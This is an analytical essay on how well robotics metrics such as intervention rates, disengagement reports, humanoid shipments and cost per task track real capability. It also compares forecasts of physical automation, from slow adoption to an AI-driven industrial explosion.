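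Local wages affect how much money a robot saves without changing what it can do, so they belong in an adoption forecast but distort a capability trend. Pony.ai expects its driverless light truck to cut the cost of freight per kilometre by 40% to 50% compared with human-driven transport, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026). The percentage saved would be smaller where drivers earn less, so hauliers in two countries could reasonably make opposite decisions about the same truck.

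Cost per task can also favour slow robots. An arm that costs $3 an hour and makes 60 good picks an hour costs 5 cents per pick, slightly less than the improved cell, though it works at a quarter of a person's pace. A warehouse with enough floor space might buy four of these arms for each worker it would otherwise hire.

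## How closely each measure follows capability

Nine measures, including cost per task, can change even when the robot doesn't. Five questions reveal most of their weaknesses: whether the task stays the same from year to year; whether the operating domain drifts; how strongly wages, prices and investment affect the figure; who reports it; and whether it changes before or after capability does.

The table ranks the measures by how closely changes in the published figures follow changes in capability, from most to least closely. The order is a judgement, and the last three measures are nearly tied.

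| Measure | Same task each year? | Domain drift | Pull of wages, prices, investment | Who reports it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and error rates | Only if the item mix is stable | Moderate | Weak | Operators, rarely | Together with capability |
| Tesla owners' logs | Roughly, everyday driving | Moderate | Weak | Volunteers | Together |
| Miles per disengagement | No | Strong | Weak | Test companies, by law until 2026 | Sometimes in the opposite direction |
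| Vehicles per remote operator | No | Strong | Moderate | Operators, rarely | Lags |
| Cost per task | Seldom | Moderate | Strong | Operators and consultants | Lags |
| Driverless miles and rides | No | Strong | Strong | Operators | Lags, then jumps |
| Humanoid shipments | No set task | Unknown | Very strong | Research firms, industry bodies | May lead |
| Industrial robot installations | No set task | Unknown | Very strong | Trade association | Lags |
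| Amazon's robot count | Mostly, carrying shelves | Slight | Very strong | Amazon | Lags by years |

Volunteer owners' logs rank above the reports that California required by law because the owners log a product they didn't make, on their ordinary drives, and keep logging as it improves. The companies in California reported on themselves, moved their test cars to harder streets as the software improved, and didn't have to report on cars in commercial service.

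Driverless miles rank only sixth because, once a fleet can run without drivers, its growth depends mostly on how many cars the company buys.

Amazon's count ranks last because it doesn't reflect how well each robot works. Most of the robots do one unchanging task, but that does little to make up for this. Humanoid shipments may rise before capability improves, but to use them, a forecaster would need to know how long before, and the series is still too short to show that.

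### Why the most informative figures are scarce

Errors and interventions happen while a robot is working, so wages and purchasing budgets have little direct effect on them. A robot enters a shipment total only after a customer has compared its price with the alternatives and found the money to buy it, so the total reflects investment more than the robot's performance.

Companies have an incentive to publish fleet size rather than intervention rates, even though intervention rates follow capability more closely. Investors see a large fleet as a sign of growth, and competitors learn little from it. Customers can use an intervention rate to judge how much help they must pay for, and competitors may learn from it where the robot performs poorly. None of the seven companies that Senator Markey questioned would disclose its intervention rate.

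Detailed figures have become public mainly when somebody had a reason to release them. California required disengagement reports, Amazon's researchers wanted to describe their methods, and Tesla owners collected their own data.

### Hybrid corn and the economics of adoption

Economists have long studied the gap between how good a technology is and how many people use it. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, examined why some American farming areas adopted hybrid seed earlier and faster than others. He fitted an S-shaped curve, the logistic, to the share of each area's corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrids:

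P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Here a determines when adoption starts (the origin), b determines how fast it proceeds (the slope), and K determines where it levels off (the ceiling). With t in years, a slope of 1 means adoption takes four years to go from 12% to 88% of the ceiling, and a slope of 0.5 means it takes eight.

*Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary corn almost everywhere. Yet once farmers could buy suitable seed, those in Iowa switched much faster than those in parts of the Southeast, so the yield advantage alone did not determine the speed of adoption.

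Profit explained much of the difference in how farmers adopted hybrid corn. A 15% gain in yield adds 7.5 bushels on an acre that yields 50, but only 3 on an acre that yields 20. Yield per acre and the amount of corn per farm together explained much of the variation in how fast hybrids spread and in the share of acreage at which they levelled off. By 1959, hybrids covered nearly all the corn acreage in most of the Corn Belt but had levelled off at 30% to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas. Yields there were so low and variable that hybrids were profitable only on better or irrigated land.

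The start of adoption followed the quality of the seed much more closely. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, so good seed arrived at different times. Griliches dated the start to the year an area reached 10% hybrid corn. Across areas, the rank correlation between that year and the year hybrids first clearly outyielded ordinary corn was 0.93. Profit still affected the start date, because seed companies entered the largest markets first.

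The date when a robotaxi fleet starts growing quickly is informative in the same way. But corn researchers could check their dates against yield trials, and robotics has few equivalent tests.

Sociologists had attributed early adoption of hybrid corn to education, personality and social position. Griliches found that measures such as living standards didn't help explain differences between states, but he acknowledged that poor farmers and poor corn land usually went together, which made the two explanations hard to separate. He also cited the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that relative profit and the size of the initial investment explained most of the variation in how fast companies adopted diesel locomotives, mining machines and other industrial innovations. Dixon (1980) reassessed the role of profitability in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, using later data and improved methods.

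Griliches had doubts about a curve in which adoption depends only on time. In *Introduction to "R&D and Productivity"* (Griliches, 1998), he recalls trying an alternative in his thesis in which adoption depended on profitability, which rose as the seed improved and as its price fell. Someone who sees only the number of adopters can't tell whether the seed got better or cheaper.

### Why adoption and capability diverge

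Suppose 100 warehouses are considering the same picking arm. Picking by hand costs 10 cents an item at 30 of them, 8 cents at 40 and 6 cents at the other 30. Each warehouse buys the arm as soon as it is cheaper than picking by hand.

| Year | Good picks per hour | Hourly cost | Cost per pick | Warehouses using the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $15 | 15.0 cents | 0 |
| 2 | 140 | $15 | 10.7 cents | 0 |
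| 3 | 200 | $15 | 7.5 cents | 70 |
| 4 | 200 | $11 | 5.5 cents | 100 |
| 5 | 300 | $11 | 3.7 cents | 100 |

In the second year the arm becomes 40% faster, but nobody buys it. In the fourth year it gets no faster, yet 30 more warehouses adopt it because the price has fallen. In the fifth year it becomes 50% faster, but the number of users stays the same because every warehouse already has one.

Buyers are also cautious. Griliches notes that almost no farmer switched all his corn to hybrids the first time he planted them. If each warehouse starts with one trial robot cell and adds more over several years, purchases can keep rising long after the robot arm has stopped improving, even if the price stays constant.

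### Improving the figure without improving the robot

Once a figure affects permits, share prices or headlines, companies have a reason to improve the figure itself. Brad Templeton warned in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop* (2019) that companies "will always develop to the test". Kyle Vogt of Cruise argued that disengagement reports were already leading companies to test and give demonstrations in easier places, according to Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*.

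Most of the measures improve when robots are given easier work. A test fleet can move to quiet streets, a warehouse can send its robot arms only simple items, and a robotaxi company can add square miles to its service area by expanding into suburbs. California's draft rules required 50,000 test miles throughout the intended operating domain. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2025) found that, in an extreme case, a company could name the whole state as its domain and meet the requirement by driving the length of California and back 30 times.

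Companies can also differ in which disengagements they count. In California's early reports, Nissan left out disengagements at the start or end of a drive, while the chipmaker Nvidia included them and Cruise listed only those from "planned tests", according to Jalopnik's *California's Autonomous Car Reports Are The Best In The Country*.

Senator Markey's office cites an anonymous former remote operator at Waymo who reportedly had to intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020. Both numbers could be right if the operator worked on cars outside California or counted interventions that California's definition of a disengagement excluded, but the senator's office found no clear explanation.

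The time limit on each attempt can also change a result. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) tested four learned policies on one robot arm, which moved spoons, towels, scissors and batteries between bins. A longer limit lowered units per hour but lengthened the mean time between failures or assists. A supplier could therefore improve whichever figure it advertises by changing how soon a person steps in.

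The choice of summary statistic also affected the rankings. One policy, ACT, ranked third on average time per item relative to a person controlling the same arm, but first on the probability that one of its attempts would be faster than one of the person's.

Human work can also move to people the figure doesn't count. Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* describes systems that depend on an engineer who restarts them repeatedly or a facilities manager who negotiates access before each run. If the supplier doesn't charge for their time, the reported cost per task falls too.

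A maker can easily raise its unit count by shipping robots to its own rental company, launching a small, cheap model or leaving retired machines in the total. Tesla has less influence over its owners' logs, but it decides which owners receive a new version first.

### Definitions and audits

Fixed definitions work best when an instrument can apply them. California's new hard-braking report specifies the deceleration, its duration and the loss of speed, so software can find the events without human judgement. Deciding whether a malfunction stopped a car from driving "reliably" takes more interpretation. California DMV also issued reporting templates that fix the units, formats and field names, and it requires companies to choose the cause of each system failure from a set list. However, a company could still tune its cars to brake just below the 5 m/s² threshold, whether or not that was safer.

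Results are harder to game when a developer publishes two measures and improving one tends to worsen the other. *Habilis-β* (2026) measures tasks per hour and mean time between interventions in the same continuous run, so a robot that avoids trouble by working very slowly completes few tasks per hour. But the standard run lasts only an hour. A robot that needs help once scores 60 minutes between interventions, and the score is undefined for one that needs no help, so the test can't distinguish a robot that needs help twice a shift from one that needs it twice a month.

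An audit can catch events that a company failed to log. Arkhangelskiy published video, sensor data and annotations for every attempt, so outsiders can recount the results. For a commercial fleet, an auditor could watch a random sample of the attempts that the company recorded as unaided. If a sample of 300 contained no unlogged interventions, the auditor could use the 3/n rule to conclude with 95% confidence that at most 1% of such attempts were mislabelled.

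### A minimum disclosure

Ando proposes that robotics papers include a short card giving the number of trials, the interventions by type, the setup effort and the conditions in which the robot can't work. Authors could write "not measured" where they had no data. A similar disclosure for commercial fleets, published every quarter, would need six items to support a capability trend:

- Task mix. The number of tasks of each kind, such as stows into free space and stows that require pushing stock aside.
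- Attempts. Every task assigned to the robot, including those it declined, and the share of all work that reached it.
- Successes. The result for each kind of task, with the distribution of completion times.
- Interventions by type. Separate counts for advice, remote control and help on the spot.
- Human hours. All the time people spend loading, restarting, supervising and repairing the robots, and correcting their mistakes.
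- Operating domain. Where and when the robots may work, how much they work in each part of that domain, and the date of every change.

Completion times are worth including because they carry more information than success rates. Arkhangelskiy compared full distributions of times and could distinguish two of the policies with 25 runs per object. Detecting a difference of five percentage points in success rates alone would have taken 600 to 1,500 runs per object.

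The counts and the amount of work must also cover the same period. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority pointed out that the draft rules would require a company to report 12 months of collisions but all the miles it had driven under its permit. A company that had driven equally far in each of three years would appear to crash at a third of its true rate. The authority also wanted miles broken down by area, road type and time of day, with the same reporting for tests and commercial services.

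With this information, an analyst can hold the task mix constant:

F* = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is the current failure or intervention rate on one kind of task, and each w is that task's share of the work in a base year. In the invented example of delivery robots that moved between quiet and busy streets, the company published figures of 25, 50 and 50 km between interventions over three years. Weighting by the first year's mix of streets changes these to 25, 25 and 50 km, which correctly places the improvement in the third year.

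This method gives no weight to tasks the robot couldn't attempt in the base year. An analyst would have to track those tasks through the share of all work that is assigned to the robot.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

Detailed reports can expose confidential information about customers as well as companies. SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, warned California that reporting on each vehicle could reveal confidential customer data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, warned of the risk to developers' business information and argued that the privacy implications would probably be untenable for privately owned cars. Both concerns are reasonable, because the times and coordinates of someone's trips can reveal where they live, and the mix of tasks in a warehouse can reveal what its clients sell.

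If only one company publishes its failures, it may look worse than competitors that publish nothing. This gives companies a good reason not to publish, but it is also an argument for requiring all of them to report.

*Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, an article by the law firm Fenwick, sets out the industry's complaint that nobody can understand disengagement data without knowing where the cars drove and why. That complaint weakens the case for withholding those details.

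Quarterly totals would address most privacy concerns, because they don't need to identify a customer or a vehicle. Protecting commercial secrets is harder. IFR merges any figure that comes from fewer than four companies, but there are so few robotaxi operators that this rule would hide almost all of their figures. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wants an open process for weighing each confidentiality claim against the public interest, because it believes ride-hailing companies in California have abused such claims.

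A company could also publish an audited index of interventions per task instead of its actual rates. With the task mix held constant, the index might fall from 100 in the first year to 60 in the second and 35 in the third. Forecasters would have the trend they need, and competitors would learn how fast the robots were improving but not how often they still needed help.

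## What the figures imply for forecasts of physical automation

Forecasters usually predict how soon machines will take over physical work by extending one of these measures into the future. This requires an assumption about capability, which they often leave unstated. Their conclusions differ enormously. IFR expects factories to install about a third more robots in 2029 than in 2025, while some researchers argue that robots could one day double the economy's physical output every year.

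### Projections of robot numbers

IFR forecasts that industrial robot installations will grow from 603,000 in 2025 to 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. That is about 7.5% a year, slightly slower than over the previous decade. Its reasons include advances in AI and sensing, demographic change and the relocation of factories. The forecast implies that better robots will add to demand about as gradually as they have so far.

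Deloitte thinks that annual shipments could reach 1 million by 2030, which would require growth of nearly 11% a year. Forecasts for humanoids show much faster growth. Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America expects shipments to rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030, as the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid falls from $35,000 to less than $17,000. Even with cheaper parts, stage shows and data-collection centres could hardly absorb that many robots, so the forecast depends on humanoids soon doing useful work.

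For comparison, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026, for Epoch AI) extrapolates recent production trends for several kinds of robot.

| Projection | Starting point | End point | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR, industrial robots | 603,000 in 2025 | 806,000 in 2029 | 9.6 years |
| Deloitte, industrial robots | 603,000 in 2025 | 1 million in 2030 | 6.9 years |
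| Bank of America, humanoids | 90,000 in 2026 | 1.2 million in 2030 | 13 months |
| Denain and Rivière, humanoid trend extended | 16,000 in 2025 | 75 million in 2031 | 6 months |

Denain and Rivière don't believe the last row. They think the current growth is probably anomalous, because it started from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing.

Near-term forecasts tend to follow shipments. With 2026 half over, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese humanoid shipments that year by 79%, from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026).

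Whether these forecasts prove accurate will depend on whose count is used. By Counterpoint's count, a fourth quarter like the third would bring the world total for 2026 to about 54,000, far below Bank of America's forecast of 90,000. The Committee of 100's much higher count for China would put the bank's figure within reach. *The $15 billion bet* (Buntz, 2025) reports that the bank's forecast for 2025 was 18,000, which was almost exactly right by IDC's count and nearly 40% too high by Omdia's.

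### Robotaxi forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of more than 330 experts and 60 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. It asked them what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless vehicles would provide in 2027 and 2030. The share was 0.27% in late 2024. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the experts' median for 2027 as 7.3%. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, expected 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

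Mayland assumed that the share would double every year:

0.27% × 2³ ≈ 2.2%  and  0.27% × 2⁶ ≈ 17.3%

The experts' median implies a doubling every seven or eight months. Waymo's rides doubled about every 13 months between April 2025 and September 2026, so Mayland's assumption has been more accurate so far. He acknowledged that his forecast could be wrong if Tesla suddenly turned many existing cars into driverless taxis, or if an accident stopped growth for a while. A year without growth would halve his 2030 figure.

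Mayland compares capability to charge that builds up in a battery faster than companies can release it city by city. His forecast therefore doesn't require an estimate of how quickly the software improves. He suspects the experts' figure is higher because they expect robotaxis to spread at the pace of AI progress.

FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026) bases its ride forecast on the number of cars. In October, its median forecast for the fourth quarter was 750,000 paid rides a week, with an 80% range of 550,000 to 980,000. Waymo's co-chief executive had set a target of 1 million. At FutureSearch's rate of 20 rides per car per day, reaching the median would require about 5,400 cars, compared with the roughly 4,000 Waymo had in October. At California's September rate of 24 rides, about 4,500 would be enough.

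In August, FutureSearch cut its median forecast from 765,000 to 713,000, just after California approved Waymo's expansion. New state filings showed that daily rides in California had fallen between April and June, and FutureSearch sensibly gave the filings more weight than the permit.

The risks FutureSearch lists for Waymo suggest that the company's technology is still an open question, though FutureSearch considers it settled. Waymo recalled its software over how the cars behaved around school buses, flooded roads and construction zones. Those are failures of capability, and Waymo has already lost rides because of them.

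Longer-range forecasts put more weight on cost. The industry experts in McKinsey's *Where to next?* expect large-scale robotaxi service worldwide in 2030 and viable driverless trucks in 2032, each a year later than in the 2023 survey. They named high costs as the biggest obstacle to development. BCG's *Autonomous Vehicles* expects large fleets in 40 to 80 cities by 2035 and also attributes the slow spread to costs. Both forecasts assume that cars that can drive themselves in a few cities will eventually do so in many more.

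### How earlier forecasts turned out

IFR's *World Robotics 2025* forecast 575,000 robot installations for 2025, and factories installed 603,000. The forecast was only 5% too low, but it missed almost half of the growth, because installations rose by 61,000 over 2024 instead of the expected 33,000. In 2020, Deloitte predicted slow growth and was right for several years, as annual sales stayed near 500,000 from 2021. Any forecast of little change is accurate while sales are flat, so a good record on this series is weak evidence that a forecaster would foresee a jump.

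Car and technology executives did much worse. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reviews 20 predictions that these executives had made by 2017 about self-driving cars. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, some as early as 2018. By Brooks's scoring, none had come true, even late.

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist whose companies have sold household cleaning robots and factory humanoids. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates attached, and he has scored them every year since. In mid-2026 he settled seven more in his latest scoring, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, and left 19 open. He counted himself right, for example, in predicting that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028.

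Most of Brooks's predictions take the form "no earlier than". A prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 is correct if it happens in 2028, in 2060 or never. The record is good evidence that executives promised too much, but it doesn't show that Brooks can predict when a robot will arrive.

Brooks is also generous to himself about Waymo. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By his own reckoning, Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco about eight years early. He does not count this as a plain miss, because remote staff help the cars. That help matters when measuring the cars' capability, but someone who had used his prediction to forecast the taxi business would have been badly wrong.

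In mid-2026, Brooks ruled out driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028, because Waymo would have to go from 10 cities to 50 in a single year. By September, Waymo served 13 metropolitan areas, up from 4 in June 2025. The same growth rate over the next 15 months would bring it to about 42 by the end of 2027. Brooks will probably be right, but the margin may be much smaller than his argument suggests.

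### Extrapolating from owners' logs

In mid-2025 a Tesla using the company's driver assistance went roughly 10 hours between critical disengagements. Suppose that a car needs to drive 500,000 miles between failures before it can do without a driver. This target is an assumption, of the same order as the average distance between major collisions for US drivers. At 30 mph, 500,000 miles takes about 16,700 hours. The number of doublings needed is

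n = log₂(16,700 / 10) ≈ 10.7

and the time needed is n/r, where r is the number of doublings a year. At the 0.6 a year that METR found for Tesla, it comes to 18 years, or 2043. At three a year, a rate typical of software and reasoning tests, it comes to less than four years, or early 2029.

The choice of starting point matters nearly as much as the rate:

| Starting point | Hours between failures | Doublings needed | Years at 0.6 a year | Years at 3 a year |
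|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 10 | 10.7 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Version 14.3, owners' logs | 44 | 8.6 | 14 | 2.9 |
| Version 15, if Tesla's claim is right | 1,250 | 3.7 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Mid-2025, counting only 1 takeover in 100 as a failure | 1,000 | 4.1 | 7 | 1.4 |

None of these estimates is a forecast. Both rates assume steady progress, which doesn't appear in the logs. Takeovers also aren't the same as crashes. If only one takeover in a hundred prevented a crash, the slow estimate would fall from 18 years to 7.

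The biggest problem with the calculation is that Waymo removed its drivers in Phoenix in 2020, five years before the starting date. It operated in a limited area with remote assistance, and the calculation accounts for neither. Tesla began running some robotaxis without a monitor in January 2026, when its customers' version 14.2 averaged only about 1,600 miles between critical disengagements. The robotaxis may run better software, but a company can evidently start on the easiest roads, with people handling what the software can't, before it averages 500,000 miles everywhere.

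The calculation is still useful for the narrower question of when a car could drive almost anywhere without a person on standby. It also shows which numbers a forecaster would have to justify.

### The case for slow automation

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks argues that people confuse the pace of research with the much slower pace of deployment. He says software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and technologies that reshape the economy need over 50 years of large-scale use. He first attended a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987. Almost four decades later, robotaxis are still a tiny share of cars, even in San Francisco.

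Events in 2026 support several parts of this argument. Reliability remained a problem for Waymo, the company with the most experience. FutureSearch reports that Waymo halted service in five cities in May because its cars kept driving into floodwater. As ordinary driving improves, rare conditions like flooding make up a larger share of the remaining problems, and each new city adds more of them.

Hardware limits production too. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million of the planetary type a year. At six per humanoid, that is enough for 500,000 robots, even if no other industry bought any. Bank of America expects makers to ship more than twice that many in 2030. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two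 years or more in the West.

Hands may be a harder limit than joints. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He thinks developers are collecting the wrong data and that walking humanoids are still too dangerous to work close to people.

Money is also a constraint, because few companies can afford to bring an urban robotaxi to market. The experts McKinsey surveyed put the software investment needed at more than $3 billion, and FutureSearch expects the Alphabet division that includes Waymo to lose $8.1 billion in 2026.

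Rules can change where a robot is deployed without any change in what it can do. Passengers in Phoenix began paying for rides in Waymo's new van on 29 July 2026, while California's utilities regulator did not approve the same model until 14 August. The van comes from China, and FutureSearch gives a 33% chance that the US government will restrict its import by the end of June 2027.

Most of these limits would loosen if robots became far more useful. Investors would accept larger losses, and suppliers would build more gear factories. In Denain and Rivière's study of how production responds to sudden surges in demand, US fighter aircraft output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. Brooks's decades-long timelines come from technologies that businesses adopted at their own pace, so they may be a poor guide to what companies would do if a robot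 could replace most manual workers.

### The case that general AI breaks the trend

Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, and Rose Hadshar have called the most extreme version of this possibility an "industrial explosion". Once AI can direct physical work and robots can build more robots, production would no longer depend on the size of the human workforce. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a later piece by Davidson and MacAskill, describes three phases in which AI first directs human workers, then autonomous factories reproduce themselves, and eventually machines build products atom by atom. They discuss the case for physical output doubling every week at some point, and how natural resources might limit this growth.

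The most detailed recent estimate is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes an AI that can do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and argues that it could also operate machines. People have done skilled work through remote-controlled manipulators since the late 1940s, which suggests to him that existing hardware is limited more by its controllers than by its strength or precision.

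Binder then uses the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaces human labour with robots and computer chips and calculates how fast the whole system could expand by making more of everything it needs. He finds it could double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Today people consume about four fifths of what they produce, whereas an automated economy could put most of its output into new capacity. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the growth rate would hardly change.

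Growth would start more slowly because few of the necessary machines exist. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and that robot production would reach tens of millions within a few years. Denain and Rivière, who assume that people still run the factories, are more cautious. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think makers could clearly produce 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

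The argument is weakest on reliability. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. At half a person's speed, it would still take only 12 weeks. But if the half-speed robot also needed a $30-an-hour helper for half of every hour, the helper would cost as much as the robot's work was worth, and the robot would never pay for itself.

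Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short, because workers freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. This argument is weaker if robots occasionally fail at all 20 tasks rather than doing 19 perfectly, because someone then has to stand by for every task.

Evidence from 2026 supports the premise about AI more than the premise about robots. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, and that language models now operate robot arms and fly drones. He also says that current systems are not close to the AI his argument requires. In factories and warehouses, the evidence still comes mostly from short trials.

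Forecasters disagree about when such an AI might arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives about a 20% chance by 2039.

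Those dates may be too late. The same experts expected the best AI model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success. A model from the AI company Anthropic had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

### Which measures would move first

The two cases differ on whether better control software would be enough. One way to test this is to compare the robot's own software with a skilled person operating the same robot remotely. If the person is much faster and more reliable, better AI could close the gap without new hardware, but if the person also struggles, the hardware is part of the problem. *PhAIL* already makes this comparison, though only for a few kinds of object.

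| Measure | If automation stays slow | If general AI breaks the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per task | Fall gradually, one task at a time | Fall sharply on many unrelated tasks, on existing robots |
| Time to set up a robot for a new job | Stays at weeks or months | Drops to days or hours |
| Cost per task | Falls mainly with hardware prices | Falls mainly because robots need less human help |
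| Humanoid shipments | Stall if public purchases shrink | Rise until parts run short |
| Industrial robot installations | Grow by 7% or 8% a year | Jump after new factories open |

A break in the trend would show up first in interventions, because a company can update the software on robots it already owns. One robot improving quickly at one job would not be enough to show a general advance in AI, since engineers have often achieved that by hand. Simultaneous improvement in driving, picking and cleaning would be much harder to explain without such an advance.

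The next signs of a boom would appear in orders and prices. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction labour when a boom starts, so higher prices for reducers and long waiting lists would suggest that one is beginning. The average price of humanoids is currently falling, which suggests the opposite for them.

In Davidson and MacAskill's first phase, AI makes human workers much more productive by directing them. This phase would be easy to miss in robot statistics, because factory output could rise while the number of robots barely changed.

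If physical automation proceeds slowly, the first clear change in the figures might be a fall in humanoid shipments. State-backed buyers and research laboratories need a limited number of robots, so without repeat orders from factories, sales could drop even as the robots continued to improve.

The worldwide count of industrial robots would change last in either case. If capability jumped in January 2028, new Chinese factories could begin production that autumn at the earliest. On its usual schedule, the IFR would publish the total for 2028 in September 2029, about 20 months after the jump.
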